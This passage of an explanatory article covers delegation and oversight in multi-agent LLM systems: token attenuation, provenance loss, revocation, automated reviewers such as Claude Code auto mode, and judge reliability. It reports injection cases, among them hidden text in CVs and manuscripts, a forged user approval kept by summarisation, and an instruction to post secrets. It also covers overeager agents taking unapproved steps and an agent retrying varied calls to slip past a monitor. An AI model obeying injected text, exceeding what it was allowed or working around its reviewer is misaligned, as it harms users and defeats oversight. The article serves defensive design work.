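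All the remaining leaks came from code review, where the agent was supposed to post a comment that outsiders could read. The gate checks whether the agent may post there but doesn't check what the comment contains.

A live model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave similar results over several turns of conversation. Attacks caused leaks in 38 of 45 workflows without protection and 9 of 45 with DelegateGuard, all 9 again in code review. In a separate test with single actions, this model proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 cases and Llama 3.2 3B did so in 44, but the gate blocked every one of these actions. Both models are small and easy to manipulate, so they are poor evidence about current models but reasonable stand-ins for a subagent that an attacker controls.

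The protection attenuation provides depends on how narrow the first grant is. When the researchers added one outside address to that grant, as a developer might for convenience, 30 of the 45 standard attacks succeeded, compared with none under the narrow grant. Attenuation still worked as intended, because every later grant was no broader than its parent, but the first grant was too broad.

### What happens when an attacker controls a subagent

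*Delegation Without Trust* assumes that an attacker fully controls the model's output, and examines what the agent can then do. It first covers the default settings of four common ways of building agents. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in limits on delegated authority. The Model Context Protocol had partial limits, such as its rule on token audiences, but it doesn't require the authority to shrink at each handoff.

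The researchers then built a broker, a piece of software between the agents and their tools. At each handoff, the broker issues a new short-lived token that covers only the subtask and works only for the agent receiving it. The broker checks every tool call against the token and logs the chain of handoffs. If someone revokes a token, the broker also cancels every token below it in the chain.

In 2,000 simulated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, an attacker who controlled a subagent could reach all 8,100 if the subagent had a copy of the orchestrator's broad credential. With the broker, the attacker could reach an average of 1.5 actions. The exact reduction has little meaning, because the researchers chose the size of the subtasks and of the simulated company. More generally, the damage depends on the subtask and doesn't increase as the company adds tools.

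The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design, such as removing a restriction or delegating a token that belonged to another agent, and it accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. An attacker who impersonated the right agent could use a stolen token, so the broker's security depends on the system that identifies agents. The tests did not include a live model. VotalAI, the company behind the study, sells a related product.

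In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) followed an attack through four agents. A supervisor assigns the task, a researcher gathers information, a validator approves or rejects the action, and an executor carries it out on a sandboxed database. The executor can itself verify a signature on the approval and compare the proposed action with a policy that no agent can change.

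In one attack, Safin and colleagues replaced the validator with a routine that held the signing key and approved everything. Every unsafe action ran when the executor made no checks of its own, but none ran when it applied both its signature and policy checks. The researchers then tested each check separately in a single run of 60 tasks. The signature check alone stopped no unsafe actions, because the attacker could sign the false approvals, while the policy check alone stopped them all.

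Signatures are still useful, but this affects who should hold the key. In the broker design, agents never hold the key that signs their tokens, so controlling an agent doesn't let an attacker create new tokens. If an agent signs its own approvals, something else has to check what it approved.

The main policy in the four-agent study repeated the researchers' own labels for which tasks were safe, so it could hardly fail. The researchers also wrote a general list of permitted actions and data without using the labels, and it worked equally well. But they had written the tasks too, and the list agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. An ordinary company's list would probably miss some unsafe actions, and an unsafe payment may differ from a safe one only in the account number.

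### Mistakes within a narrow scope

Attenuation doesn't prevent the mistake described earlier, in which a stranger's email leads an agent to pay Ana's landlord instead of her electricity company. If a payments subagent has a token for one payment of up to 100 euros to any approved payee, the payment to the landlord is within the token's limits, even if every handoff narrowed the authority.

Giving the subagent a reference to just the electricity company would help only if the stranger's email did not determine which reference the orchestrator chose. Otherwise, the orchestrator would make the wrong choice instead of the subagent.

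Narrow scopes can also add up to a broad one. One subagent might be able to read Ana's private mail, and another to message outsiders. Neither can leak her mail alone, but together they can if the first one's notes reach the second. *Bounded Agents* tries to limit this by keeping a record of earlier actions for the whole chain, with six ceilings that can only fall as authority moves along it, including ceilings on irreversible actions, data sensitivity and combining different domains. A ceiling of one irreversible action would stop a second payment, but it wouldn't show whether the first was going to the right account.

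### When a summary leaves out the source

Subagents usually work from a summary of what the orchestrator has read, and the summary may not record who wrote what. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls this provenance loss. A later agent still receives the claim but can't tell whether it came from the user, a website or another model's guess.

*Compaction Laundering* (2026) describes a coding agent that had refused to run a program from the internet and listed good reasons. A web server's response then included a line formatted as a message from the user approving the program. When the agent's software later summarized the conversation to save space, it kept all the security concerns but added that the user had approved the program. The software then discarded the original response, which was the only evidence that the approval had come from a web server.

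The same thing happens without an attacker. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested how often ordinary summaries preserve the warning that nobody has verified a claim of authorisation. Five summarisers lost the warning's meaning in 10% to 13% of cases. Programs that compress an agent's memory did worse, losing it in 36% of cases with Mistral 7B and up to 90% with Llama 3.1 8B. Those are small, older models, and newer ones may do better. But even a 10% loss compounds over several handoffs. If each of three summaries independently had a 10% chance of dropping the warning, the warning would reach the last agent only about 73% of the time (0.9³).

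A subagent can't tell a false approval from a real one by reading the summary more carefully, because both may now have the same wording. The record of the source has to be passed along separately, in labels that ordinary software attaches and no model can rewrite. A summary of several messages would then carry the labels of all of them, so one untrusted email would again mark everything after it. AgentCap doesn't yet track sources through summaries and long-term memory, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave to future work.

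Signing the summary doesn't solve the problem either. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) points out that a compromised system can put a valid signature on false evidence. The signature helps establish which system produced a record and whether anyone altered it afterwards, but it doesn't show whether the record is true.

### Stopping work that has already started

Ana cancels the task at 12:01, after the orchestrator has given a subagent a token that lasts until 12:03. Under ordinary OAuth token exchange, cancelling the original token may leave the subagent's token working. DelegateGuard and AgentCap avoid this by checking the whole delegation chain before each action, so the subagent's next call fails if the software making the check has already received the cancellation.

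In a large system, a cancellation takes time to reach every agent. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated a chain of payment agents in which messages took ten time steps to cross the network, and some operations still went through while the cancellation was spreading. Each agent had a 50% chance of acting at every step, so one that received the cancellation ten steps late would have carried out about five more operations on average.

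Short-lived tokens limit how long a subagent keeps its authority after its parent agent shuts down. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) discusses another option, a credential that stops working unless the parent regularly proves it is still running. If the credential needs a new proof every 30 seconds, the subagent keeps its authority for roughly 30 seconds after the parent shuts down, plus any network delay. A shorter interval reduces the risk but makes legitimate work more likely to fail when the connection is poor.

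Cancelling every token below the orchestrator's may not stop the payment, because the subagent may already have put it in a queue that no longer needs the subagent's token. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) therefore examines whether anything already in transit could still cause a protected action after the cancellation. Ana's bank has to check the chain again when it takes the payment from the queue, because revocation can't bring the money back once it has left her account.

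Cancelling all of a subagent's authority can also stop work the user still wants. *VERA* (2026) considers a subagent that gets authority from both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. If the user cancels the billing task, the system has to revoke only the billing agent's delegation so that the subagent can keep working on the schedule. Sometimes a temporary restriction is enough. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use, so a company could suspend payments while it investigates an alarm without cancelling the whole delegation chain.

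Someone also has to decide when authority should end. *Authorization Architectures* notes that a token may still be valid after the task is finished, and that a call that made sense as the first step may be wrong as the fiftieth. An expiry time is easy to check, but whoever sets it has to guess how long the work will take.

### Does it help to know who delegated the task?

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. It proposes a delegation token, signed by the user, that links to one token identifying the user and another identifying the agent. The delegation token can also specify limits, an expiry time and a way to revoke it.

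There is a good case for this when agents from different organisations deal with each other. In one of their examples, a hospital's agent submits a claim to an insurer's agent. Without authentication on both sides, an impostor could pose as the hospital and submit false claims. A service also can't enforce a user's limits if it never receives them. And when something goes wrong, a signed chain helps establish who was responsible, without relying on which agent appeared to have permission.

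But none of this proves that the user wanted a particular action. Like the payment log discussed earlier, a signed chain would look the same whether Ana's money went to the electricity company or to her landlord.

This objection is more serious when Ana cannot express what she means as a limit in advance. "Only read the invoices" is easy to put in a token, and a service that receives the token can refuse to make a payment. "Pay the company that really supplies my electricity" depends on a fact that the token may not contain. Authenticated delegation would have prevented the invoice failure, provided that the read-only limit reached the payment service and the finance subagent had no separate credential it could use. It offers much less protection when Ana requests a payment but a stranger supplies the details.

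In addition to identity, South and colleagues also want structured limits on files, databases and other resources, enforced by ordinary software, because they consider natural-language instructions too unreliable on their own. They say a model can translate the user's request into those limits, but acknowledge that it may make mistakes, that a prompt injection may cause it to grant too much access, and that a user reviewing the result may miss the error.

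They also suggest a way for agents to pass on limits. For example, a project-management agent sends an accounting agent a request in plain English, with a description of what the user has authorised. Before acting, the accounting agent replies with its interpretation in a structured form, such as read-only access to two columns of a transactions table. The user or the first agent then approves it.

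In the invoice case, the finance subagent would have had to reply that it was about to make a payment, which would have exposed the missing limit at step 4. Ordinary software could compare that reply with the user's original read-only permission and block the payment. If the orchestrator decided instead, it would be judging the request after reading the same email that had led it to ask for a payment.

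## Letting one system approve or monitor another

Developers often use a separate monitor, rather than the orchestrator, to judge subagents' requests. A monitor is a model or person that reviews another system's actions and can allow, block or report them. Its power to approve actions is a form of authority, and it usually bases its decisions on material written by the system it watches or by an outsider. A monitor can therefore be a confused deputy too, even if it has no tools or login.

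### Applicants who write to the screener

David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether each CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. The candidate can't add names to the interview list but the model can, so the model is the deputy. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* described such tricks as possible "at least in theory". Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, reports that some job applicants have tried this by putting white text in their résumés to deceive automated screening.

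The cases in academic publishing are better documented. In July 2025, Lin searched public preprints and found 18 manuscripts with instructions to AI reviewers hidden in white text or tiny type. Ten demanded a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three listed strengths to praise and told the model to treat any weaknesses as minor. The true number is probably higher, since authors can remove the hidden text before posting a paper publicly. One author defended the practice as a test of reviewers who misuse AI. Lin replies that a genuine trap wouldn't need to help the author, and could ask for a review of a different paper.

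Lin cites research in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own tests, however, hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked the model for critical comments. Lin also found no hidden prompts in published, peer-reviewed papers, so the 18 manuscripts are evidence only of attempts.

Software can detect hidden text by comparing the text in a file with the text legible in an image of the page. This comparison can't detect persuasion in the visible text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. In another study, AI reviewers gave favourable assessments to manuscripts that had no real experiments behind them and contained no instruction for a detector to find.

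### Why the classical remedies fall short

The recruiter could give the screening model a capability that only lets it add names to one job's interview list. A malicious CV then couldn't make the model send out personnel files. It could still get the wrong person an interview, because the capability limits what the model can do with a verdict but doesn't affect whether the verdict is right.

Strict provenance rules have the opposite problem. If everything a model writes after reading an untrusted CV is also untrusted, its verdict can't put anybody on the list. This stops the attack, but the screener can no longer do its job.

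The 2016 test for confused deputies has the same difficulty. Let V(x) be the verdict on CV x. Candidates can't write to the interview list themselves, so the screener passes the test only if

V(x) = V(x′) for all CVs x and x′,

which means giving every candidate the same answer. Rajani and colleagues would treat the screener as an endorser, which exempts it from the test but leaves open whether its approvals are sound. A more useful requirement is that V(x) = V(x′) whenever x and x′ describe the same qualifications. A tester can check part of this by adding hidden text to a CV, or rewording it, and seeing whether the verdict changes. The requirement doesn't cover lies, because a CV with an invented degree does describe different qualifications. To catch that, somebody has to ask the university.

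### The reviewer in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a separate model decides instead. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It works like this:

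1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead without review. So do edits to files inside the project, because developers can usually inspect and undo those.
2. For other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, the software sends the reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations and everything the tools returned.
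3. The reviewer gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the reviewer considers the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring in the user.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the reviewer's input so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also removes tool results because they are the main route for injected text. Suppose a file contains an instruction to post secret settings to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to comply. The reviewer doesn't see the file, but it sees a call that would send secrets to an outsider and that the user never requested.

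Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer different inputs. When it also received the explanations and tool results, it did worse on a set of real cases where the agent had gone too far. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

The narrow view has a drawback that would be serious in Ana's case. The reviewer would see her request to pay the electricity bill and a call paying 84 euros to some account number. Without the emails, it couldn't tell whether the number was the company's or the stranger's. Anthropic acknowledges that, for example, if the user never mentioned "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up. The reviewer's instructions treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised, and applying that rule strictly would block both of Ana's payments.

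The design also makes the user's messages very powerful, because they are the reviewer's only evidence of consent. When Sharma and colleagues tested auto mode by telling the agent in the user's message which call to make, auto mode allowed every call. They had to move the instruction to the system prompt to get a meaningful verdict.

Subagents create the same difficulty because the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message and makes any task look authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the handoff before the subagent starts. It also reviews the subagent's actions at the end, in case a prompt injection took effect during the run, but a suspicious result only adds a warning for the orchestrator.

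### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic first measured auto mode on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees and 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded what the user wanted. The quick first stage blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. The second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%, though with only 52 cases the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. OpenAI similarly accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms in its code reviewer, reasoning that people bypass a system that is slow or raises too many false alarms.

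In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise a force-push, which can overwrite shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "my stale job" when other people had jobs with similar names. Auto mode's reviewer missed most of the dangerous actions it examined. The agent also took many dangerous actions by editing project files, which auto mode doesn't review. In one example, auto mode blocked a command to cancel somebody else's job but allowed an edit that deleted the same job from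 a file. With file edits included, 81% of dangerous actions went ahead. Ji and colleagues warn that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the requests to be difficult.

In September, Sharma and colleagues checked which AgentDojo attacks auto mode would permit, although the benchmark's tasks are outside the coding work auto mode was built for. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) added two more tests. One used dangerous commands planted in a study of human reviewers. In the other, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions.

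| Test of auto mode | Dangerous cases | Missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not measured on this set |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the reviewer examined | 91 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Sharma and colleagues, benchmark attacks | 581 | 12.7% | 1.3% to 2.5% |
| Anthropic, planted commands | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
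| Apollo Research, after improvements | Not reported | 7% | Not reported |

The reviewer's miss rate depends so heavily on the cases tested that no single figure is representative. A designer should look for the test that most resembles the intended work. For an assistant that must pick one account from several similar ones, that is probably the test by Ji and colleagues, although Anthropic has changed auto mode since they ran it.

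Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, with ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence about the reviewer. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before concluding that Anthropic had solved the problem.

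The results for OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent, show more clearly what a reviewer adds. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 69%. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) reports much higher figures from OpenAI's own tests, in which the reviewer caught 99.3% of prompt injections and 90.3% of overeager actions. OpenAI has updated the reviewer since the Trajectory Labs test.

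### Consistent judges can still be wrong

Monitors belong to a larger group of systems in which one model judges another's work, and research on such judges helps explain why the results vary. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models and argue that simple agreement with people makes them look better than they are. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

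κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters a lot for monitors, because most actions are safe. If 99% of actions are safe, a monitor that approves everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time. But pₑ is also 0.99, so κ is zero.

On a benchmark of people's preferences between answers, the judges' raw agreement was 79% to 85%, while κ was 0.38 to 0.51. Part of that gap may come from ties, which the raw figure excludes. On questions with objectively correct answers, κ ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 depending on the model.

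Norman and colleagues also found that repeating a test can give false reassurance. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, gave almost the same verdicts each time, yet it favoured answers in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge repeated its own verdict 86% of the time, while different judges agreed only 76% of the time.

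Detailed criteria help a model judge another system's work. In *SecRespond* (2026), model judges used a rubric to grade how well agents responded to security breaches. Their scores correlated at 0.96 with those of a human expert, and 98% were within one point of the expert's. This task was easier than approving actions one at a time, because the judges had specific things to look for in finished work. A monitor's instructions can be similarly specific, for example by having it check whether the account number is on Ana's list rather than whether the payment seems reasonable.

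A model judges work less accurately when it has just produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write code and rate it. The probability that working code got a higher rating than failing code was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a new conversation, but 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same response. In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times more likely to approve code that followed an injected instruction.

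Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias. The bias appeared when the code was in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had written it. Developers can largely avoid the problem by presenting the action in a fresh conversation, as auto mode does. Developers who test a monitor only on code that somebody else wrote may not notice the problem.

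### Evidence the agent doesn't write

A monitor can get the facts it needs without relying on the agent's account if ordinary software collects them. Anthropic took this approach after Apollo Research found successful attacks. Its reviewer now receives the repository's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work. Before code leaves the computer, the reviewer also receives information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the updated reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

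Vaughan (2026) describes OpenAI's reviewer as receiving the exact request and a shortened transcript, then making limited read-only checks. These checks can resolve questions the transcript leaves open, but a reviewer that opens files may also read injected text. Having software supply facts in a fixed form, such as "public" or "private", is safer. For Ana's payment, the software could report that she has never paid this account and that its number came from an email address she doesn't recognise. The reviewer could then refuse the payment without reading the email.

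### Power to refuse

A monitor's mistakes do less damage if it can refuse actions but can't permit anything that other controls forbid. Let G be the set of calls that a gate with fixed rules allows, and M the set that the monitor allows. If a call needs approval from both, the agent can make only the calls in

G ∩ M ⊆ G.

If a call needs approval from both the gate and the monitor, an attacker who completely fools the monitor can still make only the calls the gate allows. If either approval were enough, the same attacker could get any call through. In the mailing-list thread that Karp started, Miller suggested a related rule of thumb, that a deputy is probably safe if it doesn't engage in "rights amplification", which means combining permissions to produce a power that neither party had alone.

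OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls its system "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That is accurate for the settings, since the reviewer doesn't add folders the agent may write to or turn on network access. But the reviewer does decide whether a particular action may run outside the sandbox, and its approval of that action has the same effect as a person's. An attacker who fools the reviewer can therefore get that action approved.

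Anthropic has added "hard denies", categories of action that the reviewer should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take such an action, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The reviewer no longer has to judge whether the user consented to these actions, a judgment that caused most of its misses. A model still has to recognise that an action belongs to one of the categories, so a gate is more dependable where somebody can write an exact rule, such as a list of approved payees.

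A monitor may also have no power to decide. Lin describes a conference run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence where every paper receives human reviews and an AI review without a score. Text hidden in a paper could still distort the AI review, but people make the final decision and can compare that review with the human ones.

### People who click "approve"

Human approval also fails. In the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught six commands that auto mode missed, so having both review every command would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

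The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. But the decline over a session is what one would expect from fatigue. Real users also approve 97% of requests, though this is weak evidence on its own because most requests are harmless.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about style or approach rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones. *Aegis OS* (2026) applies this idea by letting an agent work on a copy of the files and asking for approval once, before the changes reach the real ones. In scripted tasks of 30 tool calls each, this reduced the number of prompts by 94%.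 However, the user then has to review all of a task's changes at once, and the approach doesn't suit actions such as payments, which can't be tried on a copy.

Another option is to ask only about actions with serious consequences. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, lets its agents edit a user's project files freely but always asks before an agent writes elsewhere in the user's home directory, because such a change could alter the agent's own permissions.

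What the approval screen displays matters as much as how often it appears. If Ana's assistant asks "Pay the electricity bill, 84 euros?", she will say yes whichever account it has chosen, because the question doesn't name the account. She becomes the confused deputy because she has the authority to approve the payment but reads only the assistant's description of it. Cursor's users were in the same position when its confirmation screen left out the stolen data.

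The approval screen should therefore take its contents from the actual call, and the approval should be valid only for that call. If the account or amount changes afterwards, the software should ask again. This also prevents one of the mistakes Anthropic found in its automatic reviewer, which sometimes treated approval of an earlier action as consent to a similar one. An exact account number won't mean much to Ana by itself, so the bank should add something she can judge, such as a warning that she has never paid this account before.

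### When the agent has aims of its own

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might attempt something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, injected text redirects it, or it pursues a goal of its own. Blocking the action helps in every case, but what the monitor can rely on depends on the reason.

If the stranger's email has misled Ana's assistant, removing the assistant's explanation could deprive a reviewer of information they need, such as "I used the new account number from yesterday's email." But if the assistant wanted to send the money to the stranger, it could write a false explanation, and removing it would protect the reviewer. A designer who doesn't know which case applies should have software identify the source of the account number.

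*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that complete their assigned task but also take steps the user never approved, even with no attacker involved. Their explanations may be sincere but still misleading, because the agent treats the extra step as part of the task.

An agent with its own aims can also respond to a refusal by trying again. Suppose each attempt at something forbidden has an independent 17% chance of getting past the reviewer, and three blocks in a row stop the agent. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds before then is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Repeating an identical call would help less, because Sharma and colleagues found that auto mode gave the same verdict on about 95% of calls when they reran the test. Changing the call each time could help more. A stranger who sends one email usually can't learn from the reviewer's answers in this way.

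The comparison with Tymshare's compiler is weaker when an agent has its own aims. The compiler did what it was designed to do, and a customer misused it. An agent with its own aims is in the customer's position, and the monitor is the deputy. If the monitor had such aims too, a wrong approval would be its own choice rather than the result of confusion. Better evidence wouldn't prevent that, but a fixed list of payees would still keep the money from the stranger.
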